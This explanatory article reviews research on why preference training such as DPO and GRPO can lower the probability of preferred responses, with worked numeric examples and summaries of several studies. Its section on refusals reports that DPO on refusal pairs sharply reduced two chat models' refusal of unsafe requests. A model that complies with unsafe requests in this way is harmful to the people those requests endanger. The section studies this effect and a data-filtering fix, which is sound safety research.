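In four of the six settings, the preferred token was more likely at the end of the run than before DPO. Its probability rose sharply and then fell part of the way back, and the largest-fall column records only the fall. These four are not cases of likelihood displacement under the formal definition, which compares the beginning and the end, but they still show that DPO can reduce the preferred token's probability for many steps while the loss keeps improving.

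The best example of a catastrophic shift is OLMo-1B trained to prefer No over Never. After five steps, Yes had gained 0.40 on average and was among the top three gainers in all eight usable runs. But by step 25 the top gainer was "no" after a space, with +0.90, and by step 100 almost all the gains had gone to spellings of No. The early stage may be more relevant, since ordinary training uses each pair only a few times and never for 25 steps in a row.

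The preferred response can become less likely even without the SFT stage. When Llama-3-8B was trained without it to prefer Sure over Yes, its probability of Sure fell from 0.99 to almost zero. The preferred response also became less likely with IPO in place of DPO. OLMo-1B's probability of No fell from 0.88 to 0.01, although Llama-3-8B's probability of Yes fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. The IPO runs used a learning rate ten times lower, so the sizes of the falls can't be compared between the two losses.

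### How widening the gap can raise a third answer

A small example shows how preferring No over Never can raise Yes. Let the output vectors be (1, 0) for No, (1.5, −1) for Never and (−1, 1) for Yes, and let the hidden embedding start at (2, 2). The logits are the inner products: 2 for No, 1 for Never and 0 for Yes. To widen the gap between No and Never as fast as possible, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No's vector minus Never's, which is (−0.5, 1). Adding this difference twice gives:

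| Step | Hidden embedding | No | Never | Yes | Log-probability gap, No minus Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1 | (1.5, 3) | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 2.25 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.88 | 3.5 |

The gap grows by 1.25 at each step, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63 and then to 0.58. Over the same steps, the model switches from No to Yes.

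The changes in the logits explain the switch. Each step changes a token's logit by the inner product of its output vector with (−0.5, 1). Never's logit falls by 1.75, as intended, but No's also falls, by 0.5, because its vector points in much the same direction as Never's. Yes's vector lies on the opposite side of both, so its logit rises by 1.5. With much smaller steps, No's probability would first rise from 0.665 to 0.672, while Never lost more probability than Yes gained, and then fall along the same path.

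Razin and colleagues' theorem gives the general rule for one prompt and one-token answers. Writing $W_z$ for the output vector of token $z$, the preferred token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$m - \big(1-\pi(y^+)+\pi(y^-)\big)\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle - \sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}\pi(z)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle.$$

The quantity $m$ is never negative and combines the terms that push the probability up. The inner product $\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle$ is large when the two output vectors are long and point in similar directions, as those of No and Never do in the example. The sum is large when other likely tokens have output vectors that point along $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, as Yes does. A companion result states that, among tokens outside the pair, those best aligned with this difference gain the most.

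That direction may have little to do with the preferred token. In the example, its component along No's vector is −0.5, and its component perpendicular to that vector is 1. In the real models, too, the perpendicular component was larger for every pair the researchers tested. Output vectors are known to encode meaning, so a large movement unrelated to the preferred token can favour tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

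The example leaves out the movement of the output vectors, which actual training changes along with the hidden embedding. This movement adds an upward push to $m$ proportional to the hidden embedding's squared length. With the numbers above and equal step sizes, this push would outweigh the downward effect, and the probability of No would rise. The example therefore shows how the fall can happen, while the theorem gives the balance of effects that determines whether it does. The theorem is also idealized, because it assumes plain gradient descent with vanishingly small steps and treats the hidden embedding as something training can adjust directly. In a real model, training can change the embedding only through the weights of earlier layers.

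### Gradient entanglement

The same balance appears in longer responses, in a form that does not depend on how the model is built. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let $g^-$ be the gradient for the rejected response. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by $C(g^+ - g^-)$, where $C$ is a positive number that includes the learning rate. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what the step does to each response, to a first approximation:

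$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+) \approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-) \approx C\big(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big).$$

The inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ appears in both expressions. They call this gradient entanglement: the change in one response depends on the gradient of the other. The margin grows by $C\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss improves whatever happens to the two responses separately. With changes in units of $C$, there are three possible outcomes:

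| $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The preferred response becomes less likely when the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response's gradient often is longer. If the preferred response's gradient is longer, both responses can become more likely, which is unwelcome because training is meant to suppress the rejected one. In runs on Reddit summaries with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, DPO made both responses less likely.

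Shared wording is one source of similar gradients. Suppose two responses are identical except for one word in the middle. Training makes the preferred response's version of that word more likely. The gradients from the words before it cancel exactly, because both responses reach those words in the same context. The words after it can lower the preferred response's probability. The model usually gives them a somewhat higher probability after the preferred word than after the rejected one, so the push to make them more likely in the preferred response is weaker than the push to make them less likely in the rejected response.

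Suppose the model gives each shared later word a probability of 0.6 after the preferred word and 0.3 after the rejected one, with a single alternative taking up the rest. Yuan and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which training acts directly on the logits and the two contexts share them. In that setting, each shared word loses 0.24 in log-probability, measured in units of the step size. The preferred word gains 1 if the model gave the two differing words equal probability, so five shared words after it are enough to make the whole response less likely. This conclusion depends on the assumption about predictability, which Yuan and colleagues take from *Smaug*.

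They tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, using tweets with positive or negative sentiment. In one version, the preferred and rejected responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", or the reverse. In the other versions, both responses continued with the same ending, such as "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". The preferred response's log-probability rose only in the single-word version, and it fell further with the long ending than with the short one. The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for identical words were nearly parallel in some cases.

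The single-word result differs from the drops in probability that Razin and colleagues found, but does not contradict them. Whether a preferred one-token answer becomes less likely depends on the vectors involved, and those for the sentiment words were evidently arranged favourably in GPT-2 small. Yuan and colleagues assumed a fixed hidden embedding when they proved that a preferred one-token answer does not become less likely, and Razin and colleagues dropped that assumption.

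### Predicting which pairs will fall

Counting the edits between two responses would be a convenient way to spot troublesome pairs, but pairs in real datasets are mostly separate answers that differ throughout. Razin and colleagues wanted a measure that reflects how the model itself represents the two responses. Their analysis of longer responses contains a sum over every pairing of a position in one response with a position in the other. Each term is the inner product of the two hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens and on the model's predictions. On average over 69% of the coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets, so they replaced them all with 1. This produced the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

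$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_{k} h^+_k\Big\|^2,$$

where $h^+_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^-_{k'}$ is the equivalent for the rejected response. The score has the same structure as the condition for gradient entanglement, with summed hidden embeddings in the place of gradients. A high score predicts a larger fall. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

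The researchers scored a random 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions with ranked answers. They took five groups of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group for one pass. In every model they tried, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by the change in the log-probability of their preferred responses. That log-probability fell sharply in the highest-scoring group and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The pattern also held on the AlpacaFarm dataset and with IPO.

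They repeated the test with groups chosen by edit distance, then with groups chosen only by the similarity of the last hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted displacement. In almost all of those groups, the preferred responses became more likely on average. So DPO on ordinary data does not always cause displacement, at least in runs this short (16 parameter updates, from 512 pairs in batches of 32).

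Length accounts for some of the score's success. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different UltraFeedback responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same vector of length 1, a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × 150 − 100², or 5,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −7,500. High-scoring pairs in the data did tend to have longer rejected responses. The comparison did not include the plain difference in length, an obvious alternative to CHES, so it is unclear how much the hidden embeddings add beyond length.

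Razin and colleagues later ran experiments in which DPO made models refuse unsafe requests less often. For these, they used a version of the score that corrects for length. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, scored higher than pairs with one of each, which fits the idea that similarity in content also matters.

### The influence of other examples

A dataset also contains other prompts, and training on one affects the others through the shared output vectors. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues derive how much a second example, with preferred token $\tilde y^+$ and rejected token $\tilde y^-$, pushes on the preferred token $y^+$ of the original prompt $x$. The push is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, which was positive for every pair of prompts they checked in the dataset of one-word answers, multiplied by

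$$\mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde y^-] + \pi(\tilde y^-\mid x) - \pi(\tilde y^+\mid x).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A second example lowers the probability of the first example's preferred token if it rejects that token. It can also do so when the two examples don't contradict each other. Suppose the first example prefers Yes over No and the second prefers Sure over Never. If the model gives Sure a probability of 0.2 on the first prompt and Never 0.05, the expression equals −0.15. Training on the second example also makes Sure more likely on the first prompt, and part of that probability comes from Yes. This shift is harmless because Sure means the same thing as Yes, but the measured log-probability of the preferred answer still falls.

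This gives some support to the early suspicion about large datasets. Displacement can occur without more examples, but they can add to it, even when the pairs are consistent with one another.

### Falls that the loss permits at its optimum

The explanations so far concern individual training steps, while Pipano and colleagues look at where training could end up. As described earlier, they showed that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the training data. They then prove that, under one condition, every optimum of that objective gives each training response, preferred or rejected, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. They credit Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, with a similar earlier result for DPO, and extend it to other penalties.

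The condition is that, for each prompt, some response outside the training data has a reward at least as high as any response in it. The proof is then short. A training response's contribution to the penalty, $t\log t$, is lowest when its probability is $1/e$ of the reference value. The unseen response incurs no penalty, however likely it becomes. If a training response is above the $1/e$ level, moving the excess probability to the unseen response therefore reduces the penalty without reducing the reward.

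Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0.3 and all others together 0.5. Let the rewards be 1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 1 for each of the others, with $\beta = 1$:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Others | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum, penalty on all responses | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 2 |
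| Optimum, penalty on the pair only | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 2 |

Both optima have the same margin and therefore the same DPO loss, although the preferred response's probability rises in one and falls by almost two thirds in the other.

Pipano and colleagues consider the condition mild, because a dataset usually contains two responses per prompt and the model could write countless others, some of them probably better. The condition is less plausible when the preferred response is a carefully written ideal answer. The theorem also doesn't establish which optimum training will approach. The DPO loss is compatible with both, so the outcome depends on the model's starting point, its shared parameters and the optimizer. The theorem does establish that the preferred response can become much less likely even when the problem is solved perfectly, and this motivated the researchers' alternative loss,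 SquaredPO.

### Whether the fall reverses

The one-token runs suggested that the preferred response's probability can change direction during training. Pipano and colleagues checked whether this happened to individual responses in their Llama 3 run on Reddit summaries, which made four passes over about 92,900 preferred summaries. Of the summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.99% became less likely again in the second, and 99.63% did so in every remaining pass.

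A smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B, behaved differently on UltraFeedback. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 93.72% fell again in the second, but only 35.57% kept falling through the fourth. Both the model and the dataset differed between the two settings, so the comparison does not show which one caused the difference. All these figures exclude responses whose probability rose in the first pass, so they do not measure how common displacement was to begin with.

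## Where does the removed probability go?

Any probability that the two responses in a pair lose goes to other responses. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues could list the responses that gained probability, which were sometimes other spellings of the preferred answer and sometimes its opposite. Longer responses have too many alternatives to list. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a general account, which they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an already unlikely output, the most likely output gains probability and nearly everything in between loses it.

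### One push on four options

The effect comes from the gradient of the softmax function. A token becomes less likely when its own logit falls, and also when any other token's logit rises. The steepest way to lower the log-probability of a token $y^-$ does both at once, raising each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, a step of size $s$ is

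$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + s\,\big(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y^-]\big).$$

Suppose a model has four options with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01. The table shows a step of size 1 against D and, from the same starting point, a step of size 1 against A:

| Option | Start | Logit change, step against D | Result | Logit change, step against A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.69 | −0.40 | 0.45 |
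| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.20 | +0.25 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.14 | +0.14 | 0.10 | +0.14 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

In the step against D, D loses less than 0.01 and A gains 0.09. More than nine tenths of A's gain comes from B and C, which training did not target. B and C lose probability even though their logits rise, because A's logit rises further and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In the step against A, A loses 0.15 and all the other options gain.

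A's large gain in the squeeze comes from the gradient raising its logit, not from the need for probabilities to add up to one. If training lowered D's logit by 1 and left the others alone, A, B and C would share D's lost probability in proportion to their own probabilities. A would then rise only to 0.604, a much smaller gain than it actually makes.

For very small steps, an option $i$ other than $y^-$ gains probability only if

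$$p_i + p_{y^-} > \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that two independent samples from the model match, which is 0.44 at the start of the example. When training pushes down D, another option gains only if its probability is above 0.43, and only A's is. When training pushes down A, the 0.60 on the left-hand side already exceeds 0.44, so every other option gains. If the model is nearly certain of its next token, the right-hand side is close to one, so pushing down any unlikely token raises the probability of only the most likely one.

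Repetition strengthens the effect, because each gain increases the favourite's share of the next step. After five steps of size 1 against D, A has a probability of 0.98. Pushing down a likely option such as A spreads probability among the others only until that option becomes unlikely. Further steps then concentrate probability on the new favourite. By the third step against A, A has fallen to 0.10, B leads with 0.68, and C has begun to lose probability.

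Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this feedback in terms of curvature. They track the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and a prediction that puts all the probability on the rejected token. Each downward step enlarges this difference, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

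### What the proof covers

Ren and Sutherland prove that a single downward step makes the rejected token less likely and the most likely of the other tokens more likely. The proof assumes one-token outputs, a fixed hidden embedding, and training that changes only the output vectors. They describe the other effects as trends. Likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and the squeeze tends to be stronger when the model's predictions are more concentrated or the rejected token is less likely. The inequality above shows why these trends hold for small steps, but larger steps can produce exceptions. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), makes the same distinction between guarantees and trends.

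Ren and Sutherland illustrate these trends by simulating a model with 50 options. When all the options started out about equally likely, the pushed-down option's probability spread evenly over the others. In a second setting, the model gave a handful of options higher probability than the rest, and pushing down the most likely one moved its probability to the others in that handful. They then pushed down an option with a probability of roughly 0.00001 in the same model. The most likely option's probability rose sharply, and every other option's fell, including those that had been fairly likely. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 options.

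Ren and Sutherland infer that pushing down off-policy rejected responses, which often contain unlikely tokens, should squeeze probability onto the most likely token, while pushing down the model's own samples should spread it more widely. They think this partly explains why on-policy preference training often works better.

The proof leaves out the upward push on the preferred response, which DPO also applies. At the first token where the two responses differ, the preceding text is the same, so the upward push cancels the rise that the downward push would give the other logits. If B is the preferred token in the example and D the rejected one, a step of size 1 for each raises B's logit by 1, lowers D's by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. B's probability rises to 0.48, and that of A, the favourite, falls to 0.42. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation. They argue that squeezing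 still dominates where the preceding texts differ, as they do at every later position, but they leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

"Squeezing effect" describes which outputs gain probability, while "likelihood displacement" describes a fall in the probability of the preferred response. The two overlap, but either can happen without the other. Luo and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms.

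### What happened in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion). They trained the models on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of more than ten kinds of response, including the two responses in the pair, ChatGPT's rephrasings of each, good answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and shuffled words.

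During SFT, the preferred response's average log-probability rose from −130 to −90, and several similar responses rose for a while before falling. During DPO, every kind of response tracked became less likely, though in some models the preferred response first rose briefly. The preferred response fell most slowly, followed by its rephrasings, then the rephrasings of the rejected response, and the rejected response itself fell fastest. So DPO did teach the preference, even for wordings it had never used, but only by making the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

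To find where the removed probability went, Ren and Sutherland measured what they call the greedy response. At each position in the preferred response, they gave the model the text up to that point and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, a larger gain than the preferred response had made during SFT. If the responses were 100 tokens long, the top token's typical probability would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

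This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated, as expected from squeezing, but weaker evidence about which text gained probability. The tokens that the model ranks first at each position in someone else's answer do not together form a response that it would write, and the top-ranked token at a position can change during training. Ren and Sutherland also note that the most likely tokens need not form a good answer. They suggest that squeezing may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

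Two comparisons support Ren and Sutherland's reading. In the first, the tracked responses lost probability faster when the model had gone through more SFT before DPO. They attribute this to the model starting DPO with more concentrated predictions and less likely rejected responses. For the preferred responses, another possible explanation is that SFT on them also leaves their probability much less room to rise, as described earlier. The second comparison is more direct. When they made the rejected responses more likely before DPO began, the top-ranked tokens gained less probability and the other responses lost it more slowly.

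### When refusals turn into compliance

Concentrating a model's probability on fewer answers may be harmless if those answers are good. Razin and colleagues tested a case where it mattered which responses gained probability. They used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most such requests.

The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, of which the researchers used 435. For each prompt they sampled two answers from the model, and a second model judged whether each was a refusal. A refusal always beat a compliant answer. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the winner, although choosing at random gave similar results. They then trained each model on its own pairs for one pass, using 85% of the prompts. The refusal rates on those prompts fell steeply:

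| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training. The data contained no pair in which a compliant answer was preferred to a refusal, and nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

For over 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals. On these prompts, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as the one-token experiments trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, where Yes gained probability at first. Similarly, after DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with some requests for which both of its sampled answers had been refusals. Training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on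 the full data.

The squeezing effect does not readily explain this. The models' most likely answers to these requests were refusals, so if probability had moved towards the most likely output, the models should have refused more often. The rejected answers were also sampled from the models themselves, which should make them less prone to squeezing. The result fits better with the explanation based on embeddings, in which the difference between two similar responses can point in a direction that has little to do with what they share.

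The size of the drop depends partly on the settings. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest one at which the loss still fell over the run, which was 50 times the rate in their one-token experiments. One pass over about 370 pairs in batches of 32 takes only about 12 updates, so the models changed a great deal in very few steps. A lower learning rate might cause a smaller drop.

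The researchers prevented the drop in refusal rates by scoring every pair with the length-normalised version of CHES, their similarity measure, and training only on the 5% with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. Less training could explain why refusal rates stopped falling, but with these pairs they rose, and by more than when the researchers kept all the data and added an SFT term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again.

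Another dataset avoided the problem without filtering. Each pair contained a refusal and a compliant answer, both written by various other models and labelled by people. DPO on these pairs made the preferred responses more likely and did not reduce refusals. This complicates the advice to prefer on-policy data, since the off-policy pairs were safer here. However, the researchers used one-fifth the learning rate for them, so the contrast between the pairs may not explain the whole difference.

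CHES predicts how far a preferred response's probability will fall, but not which responses will gain probability. Razin and colleagues have a formula for how fast any response gains, which depends on how its hidden embeddings align with those of the preferred and dispreferred responses. But they found it hard to derive from this a general description of the kinds of response that gain. They could call the outcome here catastrophic because each answer could be classified simply as a refusal or not.

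### Tracing the final answers back through training

The squeezing account raises the question of whether pushing down rejected responses in DPO determines what the model ends up writing. Log-probability curves cannot answer this because they show the combined effect of the upward and downward pushes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) separates the two with a method called endpoint probing.

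They first train a model to the end and record its greedy answers to a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the endpoints. They then go back to checkpoints saved during training and ask, for each push on its own, whether one more step would make the endpoints more or less likely. Let $g_{\text{end}}$ be the gradient of an endpoint's log-probability, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses, as before. For one pair, the two scores are

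$$\delta^+ = w\,\langle g_{\text{end}}, g^+\rangle, \qquad \delta^- = -w\,\langle g_{\text{end}}, g^-\rangle,$$

where $w$ is the weight that DPO gives the pair, and the scores used in practice average over many pairs and endpoints. A positive score means that the push moves the model towards its final answers. The two scores add up to the score for the complete loss. If $w = 1$ and the inner products are 5 and 3, for example, the upward push scores +5, the downward push −3 and the full update +2. The downward push can score above zero only if the final answers have, on average, a gradient opposed to that of the rejected responses.

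The scores are linear approximations, so Wang and colleagues checked them by taking single training steps on copies of the model. The actual changes in the endpoints' log-probability matched the scores almost perfectly.

The first test used negative preference optimization (NPO), a method for making models forget particular examples using only downward pushes. In Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the score was positive at every checkpoint. This was expected, because only downward pushes had shaped the final answers, but it confirms that such pushes can steer a model in a consistent direction for at least 70 steps. In the larger model, the alignment weakened towards the end.

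DPO gave different results. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and first took endpoints from held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The full update moved the model towards its final answers throughout training, mostly because of the upward push. The downward push had no clear steering effect. The researchers then took endpoints from the helpfulness prompts in Anthropic-HH, which ask for similar things but come from a different source. Early in training, the upward push moved the model towards its final answers, and the downward push moved it away. Later their effects reversed. The same reversal occurred in Qwen3-1.7B between steps 120 and 150, and it persisted when the researchers sampled the endpoints at random instead of using the greedy answers.

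Pushing down rejected responses influenced DPO's final answers only late in training, and only on prompts from outside the training distribution. Wang and colleagues suggest that this late influence may help explain why DPO carries over to unfamiliar prompts better than SFT does, but they have not tested that link directly.

Wang and colleagues accept the one-step proof but object to using it to explain a whole training run that also includes upward pushes. Their objection applies to the rise from −113 to −63, which resulted from upward and downward pushes together. SFT, which only pushes probabilities up, can also concentrate a model's predictions.

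DPO may still squeeze probability despite the endpoint-probing results, because squeezing favours the output most likely at the moment of the step, while the probe measures movement towards the answer most likely at the end of training. Suppose a model favours answer A early in training and answer B at the end. An early downward push that squeezes probability into A takes some from B, so the push gets a negative endpoint score even though squeezing is taking place. Repeating the probe with each checkpoint's own greedy answers as targets would be a more direct test. The existing results do count against the stronger idea that DPO's final answers are mainly where squeezed probability collected. On familiar prompts, the upward push explains those answers better.

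A push with a negative score may still be useful. Wang and colleagues removed the downward push early in training and, in separate runs, the upward push late in training, when each had a negative score. Both changes lowered the model's win rate against its SFT version, and the researchers conclude that each push usefully restrains the other. Another of their results fits poorly with this conclusion. Their schedule, which gradually shifts weight from upward to downward pushes, beat standard DPO. In the version they chose for Qwen3-1.7B, the first 100 steps use only upward pushes, at double weight. Leaving out the early downward pushes therefore does not seem to harm the finished model, provided that they come later.

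In reinforcement learning, each push kept the same role throughout. Wang and colleagues studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and GRPO. Both raise the probability of samples that score better than expected and lower that of samples that score worse. The upward pushes moved the model towards its final answers, and the downward pushes moved it away. In PPO the two nearly cancelled, and the total was slightly below zero. In GRPO the total varied by task and stayed positive on mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues think the downward pushes keep the model exploring alternatives, but they caution that they cannot tell from the scores whether it finds better ones.

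One run of online DPO suggests that the contrast between standard DPO and both PPO and GRPO depends more on the form of the loss than on the source of the responses. PPO and GRPO learn from fresh samples, and standard DPO does not. To test whether this explains the contrast, Wang and colleagues trained with DPO on new pairs from Qwen3-1.7B, ranked by a reward model. The roles still reversed, again between steps 120 and 150.

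## Does reinforcement learning on the model's own samples do the same?

PPO and GRPO, unlike standard DPO, push down answers that the model has just sampled. GRPO is especially common for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Correct answers can lose probability under these methods too, but research on them also provides the best evidence that pushing down wrong answers improves a model.

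### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Both methods compute an advantage, a number for how much better or worse a sample did than expected, which sets the direction and strength of the push. PPO trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the reward from the text so far, and gives each token its own advantage. GRPO does without a value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

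$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose the model samples eight answers, two of them correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantages total +3.46 for the two correct answers and −3.46 for the six wrong ones.

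| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO therefore pushes down a wrong answer to an easy question much harder than a wrong answer to a difficult one. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives a compact form of the objective for rewards of 0 and 1. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, GRPO maximizes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the average score of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones, where an answer's score reflects how much more likely it has become since sampling. This is close to DPO's comparison of two responses, but it compares two groups of responses instead.

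GRPO also limits how far wrong answers are pushed down in two ways that standard DPO does not. First, once a token in a wrong answer has become a set fraction less likely than it was at sampling, commonly 20%, clipping stops it from contributing to further updates in that round. Second, GRPO trains on new samples, so a wrong answer that has become rare seldom appears again, while DPO trains on the same rejected response on every pass over the data.

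### Where the probability goes when the sample is the model's own

A sampled answer consists mostly of tokens the model gave a high probability, so pushing it down should mostly spread probability over the alternatives, with less squeezing than in off-policy training. In the four-option example, the favourite would make up 60% of samples, and pushing it down raises the probability of every other option.

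On-policy training still causes some squeezing, however. In the same example, pushing down the other 40% of samples would still raise the favourite's probability. A token with a probability of 1% is also drawn once in a hundred times on average, so an answer hundreds of tokens long may well contain a few such tokens.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for likelihood displacement in GRPO. They define "lazy likelihood displacement" more loosely than displacement is defined for DPO. It occurs when training fails to raise a correct answer's log-probability by at least some small amount $\epsilon \ge 0$, so it includes rises smaller than $\epsilon$ as well as falls.

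They tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For each problem they sampled eight answers, discarded the problem if all eight were right or all were wrong, and applied a single GRPO update. They then measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers and reset the model before the next problem. The correct answers to many problems became less likely in DeepSeek-1.5B, while in the two Qwen models the correct answers to many problems became only slightly more likely.

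The researchers repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero, so that the model learned only from correct answers. The correct answers then gained much more on most problems, often several times as much. In Qwen-Math-1.5B, however, some correct answers gained more when GRPO also pushed down the wrong ones.

Gains were smallest when the wrong answers were nearly right. One problem asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token of that answer equally, including the correct steps. Ren points out that the pushes on a step shared by right and wrong answers tend to cancel. If two of eight answers are correct and a step appears in all eight, it receives a total of +3.46 from the correct answers and −3.46 from the wrong ones.

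However, small gains are partly unavoidable. By the earlier argument about averages, the mean gain in log-probability over all the correct answers a model might write to a question cannot exceed $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. This limit is 1.39 for a question the model gets right two times in eight, and 0.13 for one it gets right seven times in eight. A larger gain on the sampled answers must come partly from making their exact wording more likely relative to other correct answers. So the large gains from training on correct answers alone do not show that the model learned more mathematics.

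Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after ordinary GRPO and 39.8% after training on correct answers only, even though the second method raises the probability of correct answers more.

Deng and colleagues therefore kept the wrong answers but reduced the penalty on selected tokens. Their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token of a wrong answer by how much lowering its probability would also lower the probability of the correct answers in the same group. The score is a sum of inner products between the token's hidden embedding and those of tokens in the correct answers, each weighted by how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. If the score exceeds a threshold, NTHR multiplies the token's advantage by a factor below 1. In the single-update test, they set that factor to zero, and the probability of correct answers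 rose more than under GRPO on every problem. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly.

The benchmark gains were smaller:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 37.8% | 39.6% |
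| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |

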